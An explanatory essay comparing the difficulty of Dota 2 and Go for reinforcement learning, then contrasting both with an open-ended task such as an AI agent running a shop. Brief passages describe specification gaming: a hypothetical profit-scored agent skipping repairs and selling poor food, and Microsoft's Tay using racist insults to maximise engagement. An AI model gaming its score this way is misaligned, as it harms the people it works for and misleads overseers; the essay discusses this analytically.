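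OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy. OpenAI concluded that researchers had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when they run at sufficient scale and have a reasonable way of exploring. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2018) had also expected that such a long horizon would require more than PPO. Irpan had thought hardware and software limited AI progress equally, but the result led him to raise hardware's share from 50% to about 60%.

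A sceptic could argue that intermediate rewards turn a long match into a chain of short ones. If an agent earns something every few seconds for actions that usually lead to victory, it only has to play each short stretch well. In the discussion that gwern started in June 2018, one commenter suspected that reward shaping was the main reason the system worked and that the problem might be intractable without it. Gwern called the time horizons "absurdly short" but replied that the one-on-one agent had done reasonably well without shaping.

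OpenAI's early defeats gave the sceptics some support. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost the third match of a public test after the audience had picked the heroes. gwern, in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, noted that many viewers thought the bots lacked a coherent strategy in the middle and at the end, as one would expect from an agent that had learned mainly to win early. OpenAI Five lost two more matches at the world championship later that month, in 46 and 52 minutes. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.

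The victory over OG didn't settle the question, because the two matches lasted only 38 and 21 minutes. gwern asked whether OpenAI had repaired the system's long-term strategy or had only made its opening so strong that OG never got to test that strategy. Other results suggest at least some improvement. In October 2018 OpenAI Five won two matches of more than 48 minutes against the professional team Lithium. Berner and colleagues also report that early versions fought constantly and couldn't recover once they fell behind, while later ones avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing.

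The sceptical reply therefore seems partly right. Frequent rewards, written by people who knew the game, account for much of how fast the agents learned and probably for some of their final strength. But agents that learned only from winning or losing still became competent, without frequent rewards to divide the match into short games. OpenAI never tried this at full scale, so we don't know whether it would have been enough to beat the world champions.

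### What an episode supplies

Even the agents that received no intermediate rewards benefited from training in episodes. Each match ended clearly, the game program declared a winner, and the next match started with an undamaged base.

The clear end of a match gives the value estimates a known point to work back from, because the remaining reward is exactly zero once an ancient has fallen. At the end of a 34-second stretch, the match continues, so training has to use the network's own estimate of the remaining reward. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, cites earlier research which found that confusing a real end with an artificial cut-off biases value estimates. *ReBound* (2026) describes a similar problem in a vehicle that learns to drive fast. The usual training method treats a collision as the end, with no further reward, even though the vehicle recovers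 and drives on, so the agent learns from a crash penalty that the reward function doesn't include.

An agent can learn without episode endings if its rewards are suited to a continuous task. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. In the standard version, a fall ends the episode. When they made the task one continuous run and put the robot back on its feet after each fall, it learned to dive forwards repeatedly, because diving was faster than hopping. After they removed a constant reward for staying up and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, the robot learned as well as it had with episodes.

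Removing restarts did more harm in another simulation, where a robot arm with two joints had to reach a series of targets. The arm learned the task when it returned to its starting position every 50 steps, but without these returns, most of ten training runs failed or went much more slowly. The arm often stood still or got stuck at the limit of a joint, whereas each restart had moved it somewhere new and made it more likely to find a target. Farrahi and Mahmood recovered the lost performance by making the arm's actions more random whenever its results stopped improving, and this also worked on a real robot.

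In that experiment the arm could always move away from where it was stuck. In other tasks, the robot needs a way to restore the starting conditions, and *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) summarises how robots have done this without human help. Some learn a second behaviour that undoes the first. Others practise a series of tasks in which each one ends where the next begins. These methods work only if the robot can undo what it has done.

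In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) compared an agent that could restart with one that could not. Each agent used a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table, and an object that fell off was out of reach for good. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which the agent without restarts got permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95%. The agent with restarts never got stuck. When a shelf within the arm's reach caught the falling objects, the agent without restarts never got permanently stuck either, even though just as many objects left the table.

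A small risk is enough to cause this if it never goes away. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, an agent has only a 14% chance of making 20,000 decisions without one. Such a mistake ends the learning unless the agent can restart, in which case it loses at most the rest of the episode. In a simpler task, with a trap on the way to the goal, Shaik and Venkataraman found that agents with learned undo behaviours still got caught. MoReFree, an agent that planned ahead with a learned model of its environment, also got caught while exploring, but its finished policy crossed the trap at high speed and always escaped.

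## Was Dota harder for machines than Go?

Each of Dota's properties required something that Go did not, such as remembering what the fog hides or working out how much each of 20,000 decisions contributed to the result. Whether Dota was harder overall depends on the measure. Dota looks harder by the number of possible games and by the amount of practice its best program needed. By computing power, the two games are either roughly equal or a hundred times apart. Go was harder by years of research, since programmers had worked on it from the 1960s until AlphaGo won in 2016, while OpenAI went from its first one-on-one agent to beating OG in about two years.

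### Counting possible games

If a player has b options at each of d decisions, a game can go in bᵈ ways. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 moves, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, sequences. For a single Dota hero making 20,000 decisions, OpenAI's early count of 1,000 valid actions gives 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences. The later count of 8,000 to 80,000 actions gives roughly 10⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

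These numbers depend heavily on how often the agent acts. With half as many decisions per match, half of the zeros would disappear.

A large number of possible sequences doesn't by itself make a game hard. Suppose two players each name 20,000 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the higher total wins. Each player has as many possible sequences as the Dota hero, but can play perfectly by always naming 1,000. The count matters for a program that examines every possibility, but Go's 10³⁶⁰ sequences are already too many to examine.

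### Computing power

The amount of computation used in training shows the resources a successful program needed. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measures it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| System | Game | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five when it beat OG | Dota 2 | 770 ± 50 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Rerun | Dota 2 | 150 ± 5 | 1.3 × 10²² |
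| AlphaGo Zero, higher estimate | Go | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero, lower estimate | Go | 7.5 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | 22 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess and shogi | 1.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| KataGo | Go | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned without any human games. Depending on the estimate, AlphaGo Zero took either more than twice as much computing as OpenAI Five or about a hundredth as much.

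*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the higher estimate. It fits OpenAI's statement that training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet took about 0.0055 petaflop/s-days, and 300,000 times that is 1,650. This may not be independent confirmation, since Carey was discussing OpenAI's analysis. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) also puts AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ operations. Rahman, Owen and You work at the research institute Epoch AI, yet Epoch AI's own data are the source of the lower estimate and the other Go figures in the table.

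The estimates most likely differ because the lower one leaves out self-play. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 simulations before each move, and nearly all of them used its neural network to evaluate a position. It therefore did far more computing while playing games than while learning from them, and an estimate that counts only the learning would be hundreds of times lower than one that counts both.

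OpenAI Five's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days also leaves out self-play. Berner and colleagues counted only the work of updating the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the network during matches took another 30%, the game engine 30%, and everything else 10%. Although running and updating the network cost about the same, running it took fewer operations. Each decision required one pass through the network during the match and was used about once for learning, which takes roughly three times as many operations as that pass. Including play would therefore raise the total by about a third, to a little over 1,000 petaflop/s-days.

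If this explanation is right, Dota took about a hundred times as much computing as Go for learning alone (770 against 7.5). With self-play included, AlphaGo Zero took nearly twice as much as OpenAI Five (1,860 against about 1,000). OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate only to within a factor of two or three, so the second difference could be estimation error.

Later programs also needed much less computing. By Epoch AI's figures, the 2019 Go program KataGo used about one twenty-eighth as much as AlphaGo Zero, and Rerun used a fifth as much as OpenAI Five. The computing needed for an early success therefore depends heavily on how good the methods were at the time.

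### Practice

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI, an average of 250 years per day of training. At 45 minutes per match, this is more than 500 million matches. A person who had played without a break since Dota 2 came out in 2013 would have had less than six years of practice by then.

AlphaGo Zero needed far less practice. Carey estimates that it overtook AlphaGo Lee after about 2.5 million games, which would take nearly 300 years at an hour each. On this basis, OpenAI Five practised about 160 times as long, played about 200 times as many games and made about 28,000 times as many decisions.

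Search probably explains much of this difference. OpenAI Five learned only from what happened after the actions it took, whereas AlphaGo Zero also explored moves that it didn't play. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so it examined about 6 × 10¹¹ positions in those 2.5 million games. OpenAI Five made about 10¹³ decisions. If each simulation counts as experience, the ratio of OpenAI Five's experience to AlphaGo Zero's falls from 28,000 to about 18.

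### Why the comparison isn't clean

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five differed in method as well as in the game they played. AlphaGo Zero searched ahead and learned only from who won. OpenAI Five did not search, but it received rewards during the game and used scripts for some decisions. The lack of search increased the amount of training Dota required, while the rewards and scripts reduced it. We don't know how far these effects cancel out.

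OpenAI Five also played a reduced game, with only 17 heroes and a few items removed. Scripts bought items, decided which ones a hero kept in reserve, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. These limits made the problem smaller, so the resources needed to master full Dota are unknown.

Beating the world champions is also a different standard in each game. People have studied Go for more than 2,500 years, while Dota 2 was less than six years old when OG lost. Dota's champions may well have been further from the best possible play, which would make them easier to overtake. AlphaGo Zero also kept training after it had passed AlphaGo Lee, so its total includes more training than it needed to reach that level.

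The totals also don't show which of Dota's properties made it difficult. In June 2018, Irpan thought the hidden map made the game harder but noted that the one-on-one agent had already handled it. He considered the many possible observations and actions annoying but manageable, and the long wait for a result seemed to him the real obstacle. This was an informed opinion, but better evidence would come from training the same kind of agent on Dota with the whole map visible, or with pauses for each decision, and comparing how much training each version needed. OpenAI published no such results.

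### From two losses to beating the champions

OpenAI Five lost both its matches at The International in August 2018. Before the tournament, OpenAI considered the agent very good but probably not yet as good as the best humans, and Irpan gave it about a 50% chance of beating a professional team. In the days before the event, OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of Dota and limited each team to a single courier. Its researchers also kept changing the learning rate, which controls how much each update alters the network, hoping for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues later listed these learning rate changes among their "bloopers" and concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

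Eight months later, OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. The amount of play used in training rose less, from about 10,000 to 45,000 years, partly because OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory just after the tournament. This raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million, so learning from each decision took more computation.

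The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the version that played at The International. This exaggerates the improvement, because the games used the latest release of Dota, which the older version had never trained on. OpenAI had no other way to compare the two versions.

### Surgery

The rules of Go stayed the same throughout AlphaGo's development, but Dota's changed while OpenAI Five was training. OpenAI switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. Its engineers also kept adding support for more items, actions and observations. A new observation or action changes the shape of the network, so the usual approach would be to restart training from random play.

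OpenAI instead developed methods, which it called surgery, for altering a trained network without changing how it played. To enlarge a layer, it gave the new units random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero. Suppose part of the network outputs 3, and a new unit produces 5. The new unit adds 5 × 0, so the output is still 3. Training can then gradually move the connection away from zero if the unit is useful. Random outgoing connections would have added noise to everything that followed, and the large corrections needed to remove it would have destroyed what the network had learned.

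This method keeps the agent's play exactly the same when only the network changes. When the game changed, OpenAI could keep the agent's play only approximately the same, then let it adapt through further training. OpenAI performed more than 20 successful surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed.

Training Rerun from scratch on the finished game took two months. Without surgery, repeating this after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months, although Berner and colleagues admit that they would then have made fewer changes. But after its many changes, OpenAI Five stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached, and Rerun was still getting better when OpenAI ended the run.

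Surgery also left OpenAI Five with 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment, which should have made no difference to what the network could learn. When a team member set them to zero while debugging, the agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same parameters always made the agent worse, and the team could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

The 770 petaflop/s-days include the extra compute used because OpenAI was developing the system while training it. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days are closer to what this version of Dota required, but OpenAI could start Rerun only because it had already settled the design during the longer project.

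### Would more heroes have been much harder?

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of a larger hero pool in small training runs. With 80 heroes, the agent learned about 20% more slowly than with 17. They suggested that a full-scale run with 80 heroes might reach a similar level with about 20% more training, but warned that the slowdown could grow later.

A bigger problem with this estimate is that OpenAI tested every agent using only the five heroes in the smallest pool, to make the runs comparable. The result shows that practising with many heroes does little to slow progress with a few, but not how well an agent trained on all 80 could play the other 75.

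OpenAI's results with 25 heroes were less encouraging. After several weeks of training with this larger pool, the agent played at about the 95th percentile of Dota players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the OG match, so OpenAI went back to a smaller pool. The network may have been too small, or the agent may have needed more time to learn the new heroes. OpenAI also suspected that the choice of opponents slowed learning, since an agent learning a new hero had to face copies of itself that had already mastered the old ones. Neither result shows whether the system could have beaten OG with all 117 heroes.

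### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI wanted to find out whether people could reliably beat the system with unusual strategies, as they had beaten the one-on-one agent. OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

In 3,140 of the games counted as wins, the human players left before the end, sometimes as soon as the teams had chosen their heroes. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. That figure is probably a little too low, because people mostly abandoned games they were losing. But some must have left for other reasons, such as a lost connection, so the 99.4% that counts these games as wins is probably a little too high.

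Neither percentage rules out a serious weakness. If one team in a hundred knew a strategy that always worked, and every team played equally often, OpenAI Five could still win 99% of its games. The 29 teams won 42 games, so at least one won more than once. The totals don't show whether the winning teams had found a weakness or were just very good at Dota.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs had this kind of weakness too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was poor at ordinary Go.

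The attacker's main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the weakness, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the ring.

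All the stones were visible throughout, so hidden information didn't cause the mistakes. A program can play better than every human in normal games and still misjudge positions that rarely occur in its training. OpenAI Five may have had similar weaknesses. Four days of public games tested it much less than a program trained to beat it would have, and OpenAI retired the system soon afterwards. We therefore can't say which game produced the more robust program.

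### Can unlimited practice show intelligence?

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to using skill at any game as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so its skill shows little about how well it would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its experience, its prior knowledge and how different the new tasks are.

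OpenAI Five is one of Chollet's examples. It had 45,000 years of practice at a restricted version of the game, but non-champion players found ways to beat it within days of its public release. The trial with 25 heroes also fits the objection. At the project's average rate of 250 years of play per day, even three weeks of training would amount to more than 5,000 years, and the agent still hadn't reached professional level with the larger pool of heroes.

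OpenAI accepted part of this criticism in advance, acknowledging that its methods needed an amount of experience that could be impractical to gather outside a game or simulator. It called reducing that amount a next challenge. Berner and colleagues also concluded from their experiments on reusing data that the algorithms learned very inefficiently. OpenAI argued in its defence that a simulator can sometimes supply the missing experience even when the final task is physical.

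OpenAI Five arguably did more than memorise. It never trained on human games, but it beat human teams whose style differed from its own. With millions of possible line-ups and 20,000 decisions per match, it constantly met new situations. This is real generalisation, though within a single game. Comparing its 45,000 years of play with a professional's few thousand hours is also somewhat unfair, because people come to Dota already knowing how to plan, cooperate and recognise a threat. Chollet's definition allows for this by counting prior knowledge, but there is no agreed way to measure what people learn in childhood in years of Dota play.

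Chollet's objection undermines the inference that a system that beat OG is generally intelligent, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's narrower claim that existing algorithms could master such a game with enough practice. The objection also applies to Go, since AlphaGo Zero's hundreds of years of practice are far more than a person could manage.

### Warcraft III on one desktop

A recent project suggests that training an agent for this type of game may no longer require a data centre. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes an agent for Warcraft III, the strategy game for which Dota began as a fan-made modification. The agent's creator, who posts on Reddit as ToraxXx, trained it on a single computer. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a similar game, took about 10²³ operations.

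The agent beats the game's built-in "insane" opponent in 90% of games. That opponent sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. Like OpenAI Five, the agent reads numbers from the game instead of looking at the screen. ToraxXx said a faster game simulation helped make the project feasible.

Voss calls the method self-play, which means playing against copies of oneself, but the article describes training against the built-in opponent. The system continually adjusted that opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games. This keeps the results informative, because if an agent always wins or always loses, the results don't show which choices were better. The article doesn't explain how this training fits with self-play.

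The result is weak evidence of what it takes to reach professional level, because the agent's reported wins are against the built-in opponent, not professional players. A fixed program can be much easier to beat than a professional team, even when the program has unfair advantages. In OpenAI's Dota ratings, the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was almost 150 points above the scripted program, and a gap of 8.3 points meant the stronger side would win 80% of games.

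## What do open-ended real tasks have that Dota lacks?

Berner and colleagues, whose project covered only Dota, hypothesized that their methods would work in any continuous, zero-sum environment with two teams, provided that computers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Most jobs don't meet these conditions. Running a small shop, for example, is neither zero-sum nor a contest between two teams, and nobody can run a hundred thousand copies of a shop to find out which prices work best.

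Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to run the shop for a year. A task is open-ended if its goal, permitted actions or end point is not fully specified in advance. This one has an end date, but its goal and permitted actions are left open.

### Nine obstacles outside the simulator

By 2020, reinforcement learning had beaten champions in simulated worlds but was spreading only slowly beyond them. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, traced this to nine challenges, which they illustrated with robots, medical advice and recommender systems. They thought that a method able to handle all nine would be ready for a large number of real problems. Dota poses four of them:

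| Challenge | A match of Dota | A year in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | No: 45,000 years of practice | Yes: one year, lived once |
| Delays in sensing, acting or reward | Yes: the result can come 45 minutes later | Yes: a reputation takes months |
| Very many observations and actions | Yes | Yes |
| Limits that the agent must not break | No | Yes: food safety, wages, tax |
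| Hidden or changing conditions | Yes: fog and opponents | Yes: customers' wishes, rivals' plans |
| Several goals, or a badly specified one | No: only winning counts in the end | Yes |
| Very fast decisions | Yes | Rarely |
| Learning from old records | No: the agent makes its own data | Yes, at the start |
| Explaining decisions to people | No | Yes, to the owner |

All but one of the differences in the table make the shop harder than Dota. The exception is speed, since a shop rarely needs a decision within a fraction of a second.

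### Practising without an exact simulator

Dota has an exact simulator because the game is a program. OpenAI Five trained in the same engine in which it played OG, so what it had learned about the engine still applied in the match. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out that all the celebrated results in games came from worlds that a computer can simulate perfectly. Simulations could teach her robots basic physics but missed the details of how surfaces touch, so tasks like screwing on a bottle cap still required practice in the real world.

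A shop would need simulated customers, and a small error about them can do a lot of damage. Suppose the shop buys milk at 80 pence a bottle and has always sold it at £1, with 100 sales a day. In reality, each extra penny on the price loses one sale a day. The simulator's builders have no data on other prices, so they guess that each penny loses only half a sale.

| Price | Daily profit in the simulator | Actual daily profit |
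|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| £1.40 | £48.00 | £36.00 |
| £1.90 | £60.50 | £11.00 |

An agent trained in this simulator will charge £1.90 and earn little more than half of what the shop made before. The simulator was exactly right at £1, the only price it had data for, but training for the highest simulated profit pushes the agent towards prices where the simulator overestimates profit. *General Agents Need World Models* likewise argues that the performance of agents that plan ahead is limited by the accuracy of their world model.

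Engineers can repair a simulator once they see it fail, but doing so may take a large team. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with two reinforcement-learning researchers, the host Sonya Huang said that many newer self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adjusted them for real roads. Javed replied that large teams had built those simulators and surely had to correct them several times. He asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which we can hire such a team. Sutton added that no program can reproduce what is going on in other people's minds, which matters a good deal in running a shop.

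Sutton and Javed have a stake in this argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The self-driving example shows that an inexact simulator can be very useful. But Javed's point about cost holds for a small shop, where the simulator could easily cost more than the shop earns in a year.

The alternative is to practise on the shop itself, which is slow. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that there is often only one copy of a real system, and that some systems allow a decision only every few hours or even months. Suppose a new layout would raise daily takings by 1%, while takings normally vary by about 15% from day to day. To distinguish that gain from chance by two standard errors, the agent needs to try each layout for 8 × (15/1)² = 1,800 days, which takes nearly ten years in all. OpenAI Five gathered ten years of practice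 in less than an hour. Self-play can't supply the missing practice either, because playing against a copy of itself wouldn't show the agent how customers respond.

A human shopkeeper couldn't detect a 1% improvement within the year either. People manage because they already know a lot about shops and customers when they start, and an agent would need some substitute for that knowledge.

### Mistakes that outlast the match

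OpenAI Five could learn by losing. When a hero died, its team lost some reward and the hero came back to life, and after a lost match, a new one began. The shop agent learns while real customers are buying from it, so its experiments affect them. If it tries selling chicken a day past its date, customers may get sick, and the agent can't undo that by starting over.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express such limits as a constrained problem. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

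R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every limit k,

where R is the total reward, Cₖ is how much the policy does of some unwanted thing, and Vₖ is the most that the operator will accept. In the shop, R might be profit, C₁ the number of unsafe items sold, with V₁ = 0, and C₂ the chance of missing a wage payment, with V₂ = 1%.

Writing the formula is easier than working out the limits that go into it. Violations are rare in the records of a well-run business, so an agent that learns from those records sees few examples of what to avoid. Operators also take many limits for granted and never state them. An engineer can add a separate program that blocks dangerous actions, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent unaware of the limits may come to rely on that program.

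Some mistakes also end the learning, as when the robot arm pushed objects off a table for good, and this changes which decisions are sensible. Suppose that every month the agent can stake all the shop's money on a purchase that is equally likely to increase it by 60% or halve it. The average gain is 5% a month, so across very many copies of the shop, the average balance would grow by about 80% over a year. But a shop with six good months and six bad ones ends with 1.6⁶ × 0.5⁶, or 26%, of what it started with, and fewer than one shop in five ends the year ahead.

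A shop owner might face a monthly gamble with equal chances of halving the shop's money or increasing it by 60%. An agent trained to maximise average money over many copies of the shop would accept every month, but the owner, who has only one shop, should refuse. Someone has to notice that the obvious reward, average money, is wrong. A better reward, such as one based on the logarithm of the shop's money, would remove the problem. It counts a halving as heavily as a doubling, so an equal chance of a 60% gain would not make up for the possible loss.

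### Who decides the score?

Dota's rules determine who wins each match. OpenAI added its own rewards for gold and towers, but it could always check them against the share of matches won. If the agents had learned to collect gold at the expense of winning, OpenAI would have seen it in the win rate.

The shop has no such check. An agent scored on yearly profit, the obvious measure, could raise it by skipping a £2,000 repair to the freezer, letting the shelves run empty in December and selling poor food to tourists who won't come back. Each of these would improve the accounts on 31 December but leave the owner with a worse shop. Adding terms to the score would help, but someone would then have to put a value in pounds on an hour of the staff's free time and on a regular customer's trust. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the same difficulty in recommender systems, whose operators want more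 engagement and revenue but also variety and fairness.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, shows how badly a system can behave when it pursues a simple score. Its objective was to engage people, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

Somebody has to turn a loose request into a definite task before anyone can choose how to score it. Even Dota required this. Berner and colleagues describe translating the vague problem of playing a complex game at a superhuman level into a detailed objective. They chose what the agent would observe, which actions it could take and which decisions to leave to scripts. People can turn scientific questions into games in the same way. Foldit, an online game from 2008, scores players on how stable a protein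 they can fold.

People did this work before any learning began, but in the shop it continues. When the owner says "keep the regulars happy", the agent has to work out who the regulars are and how much it may spend on them. General models can do some of this because they have learned how people use words. In one test, a model had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched for the tallest building *completed* that year, while the later o1-preview understood the request correctly.

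### Things that nobody has listed

OpenAI Five worked from fixed lists of units and actions. It could not see or do anything outside these lists, and it didn't need to, because Dota contains only what Valve's programmers put there. Running a shop has no such fixed lists. A shopkeeper can start selling coffee, take in parcels for a delivery company or ask the landlord for a lower rent. The council can dig up the street, and a rival can open next door.

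A very long list can still be complete. Some recommender systems choose among billions of items, all of them in a database. An agent that works by writing emails also has a complete list of actions in a formal sense, since it picks from a finite set of characters, but this doesn't help much. Although it could write any possible email to the landlord with those characters, it still has to think of asking about the rent and guess how the landlord will react.

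*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) argues that game research has mostly neglected Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics for events whose odds nobody has any basis for calculating. The uncertainty in games usually comes from the player's ignorance, which shrinks with practice, or from chance, such as the roll of a die, for which a player can learn the odds. The paper's example of Knightian uncertainty is a game of chess in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop, so that what the program had learned about the game no longer holds.

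Bayes' rule lets an agent revise its beliefs about a hidden enemy, but it can't lead the agent to the truth if the truth is not among the possibilities the agent considers. For example, the shop agent might consider only two possibilities, that 40% or 60% of visitors buy bread, and start with equal belief in each. The true figure is 52%. After 500 visitors, 260 have bought bread and 240 have not. Each buyer multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each non-buyer divides them by 1.5, which leaves odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The agent is now 99.97% sure that 60% of visitors buy bread, so it orders too much.

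Adding more percentages to the list would fix this example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that no similar fix works for the world as a whole. An agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than that environment, so it can't store even one fully accurate description of it, let alone a collection from which to rule out the false ones. The real world therefore isn't among the agent's hypotheses. MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI safety, calls this the realizability problem in *Embedded World-Models* (2018).

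### Small worlds and big ones

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a small world, a person can list every state that might be true and the consequence of each act in each state, so they can choose a complete plan at the start. Savage thought it absurd to ask this of anyone planning a whole life, and added that people can't fully manage it even for a picnic or a game of chess.

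His inclusion of chess shows that a world can be too large in two ways. The complete list may be too long to work through, as in chess, Go and Dota, or nobody may be able to write it, as in the shop. Faster computers and better approximations help when the list is too long, but when nobody can write it, they help only with the part that someone has thought of.

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, which they also set out in a short 2024 paper, is that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent must therefore approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is currently dealing with. For example, an agent running a seaside shop should devote its limited memory to ice cream and day trippers in July, and to something else in November. Sutton concludes that an agent must keep learning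 for as long as it acts.

Researchers often study this idea by imposing a limit on the agent. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider this somewhat arbitrary. They instead treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment, so that the environment constrains it however large it becomes. In *RL in Big Worlds*, a workshop call for papers, Vincent (2026) defines a big world more loosely as an environment that is more complex than the agent and only partly visible to it, with the agent seeing just a small portion.

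By that looser definition, Dota is also a big world, with a hidden map, nine other players, and far more possible situations than OpenAI Five's network could store. Yet the copy of OpenAI Five that beat OG did not learn during the matches, so size alone can't explain why the shop is harder. The difficulty also depends on how closely future situations resemble the agent's training experience. In Dota, they resemble it closely until Valve changes the rules.

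Savage wrote about decisions, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues about engineering, and Sutton and Javed about learning, but they all say that an agent in a real task can't work everything out before it starts. They disagree about the remedy. Savage applied his theory to small problems that one can isolate from the rest of life. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues look for methods that handle each challenge, and Sutton and Javed want agents that never stop learning.

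### How much does messiness hurt?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has tried to measure how much such features matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 properties that METR expected to make real work harder than its tests. Two contractors and a researcher went through about a hundred software and machine-learning tasks and marked which of these properties each one had. A task's messiness score is the number of properties marked for it.

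The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues rated writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

This relation can't continue in a straight line. A research paper is 6 to 12 points messier than the average task in the test, so a straight line would lower the predicted success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points, which could put it below zero. Nobody has measured success rates for tasks that messy, and the shop is probably one of them.

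Agents nevertheless improved as fast on the messy tasks as on the clean ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves of the set between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness therefore seems to have delayed progress without stopping it, at least up to a messiness score of 8. Kwa and colleagues caution that they picked properties they thought would trouble the models of the time, so they may have overestimated the effect, and it may not apply to later models.

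Dota has several properties of open-ended real tasks. The environment changes even if a player does nothing, teammates coordinate in real time, and players can't return a match to its starting state. Whether Dota has some of the other properties is debatable. Towers are a limited resource that players can't replace, but gold and health come back. It's also unclear whether players have a good chance of making an early mistake that permanently lowers their best achievable score, since losing a tower early makes a win less likely but still possible. Whether a match counts as a novel situation depends on how different one line-up of heroes is from another. Dota clearly lacks the property of being a real-life problem or a stand-in for one.

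That gives Dota at least three points on less than half of the list, about as many as METR's average task gets on the whole list. A messiness score can therefore miss much of the difference between playing Dota and running a shop, because it describes a single attempt at a task. OpenAI Five's great advantage was that it could make hundreds of millions of attempts.

Agents struggled when they had no feedback on whether their answer was right. They also tended to guess instead of looking things up. In one task, they invented commands for a piece of software even though they knew its manual was available, and opened the manual only after an error. METR also tried some models on real jobs from its own code. One job was to write simple comments in ten files, which took the people who maintained the code less than five minutes. The models failed all 30 attempts. They knew the programming tools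 but seemed to struggle with the wider context, which a new shop manager also lacks on the first morning. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

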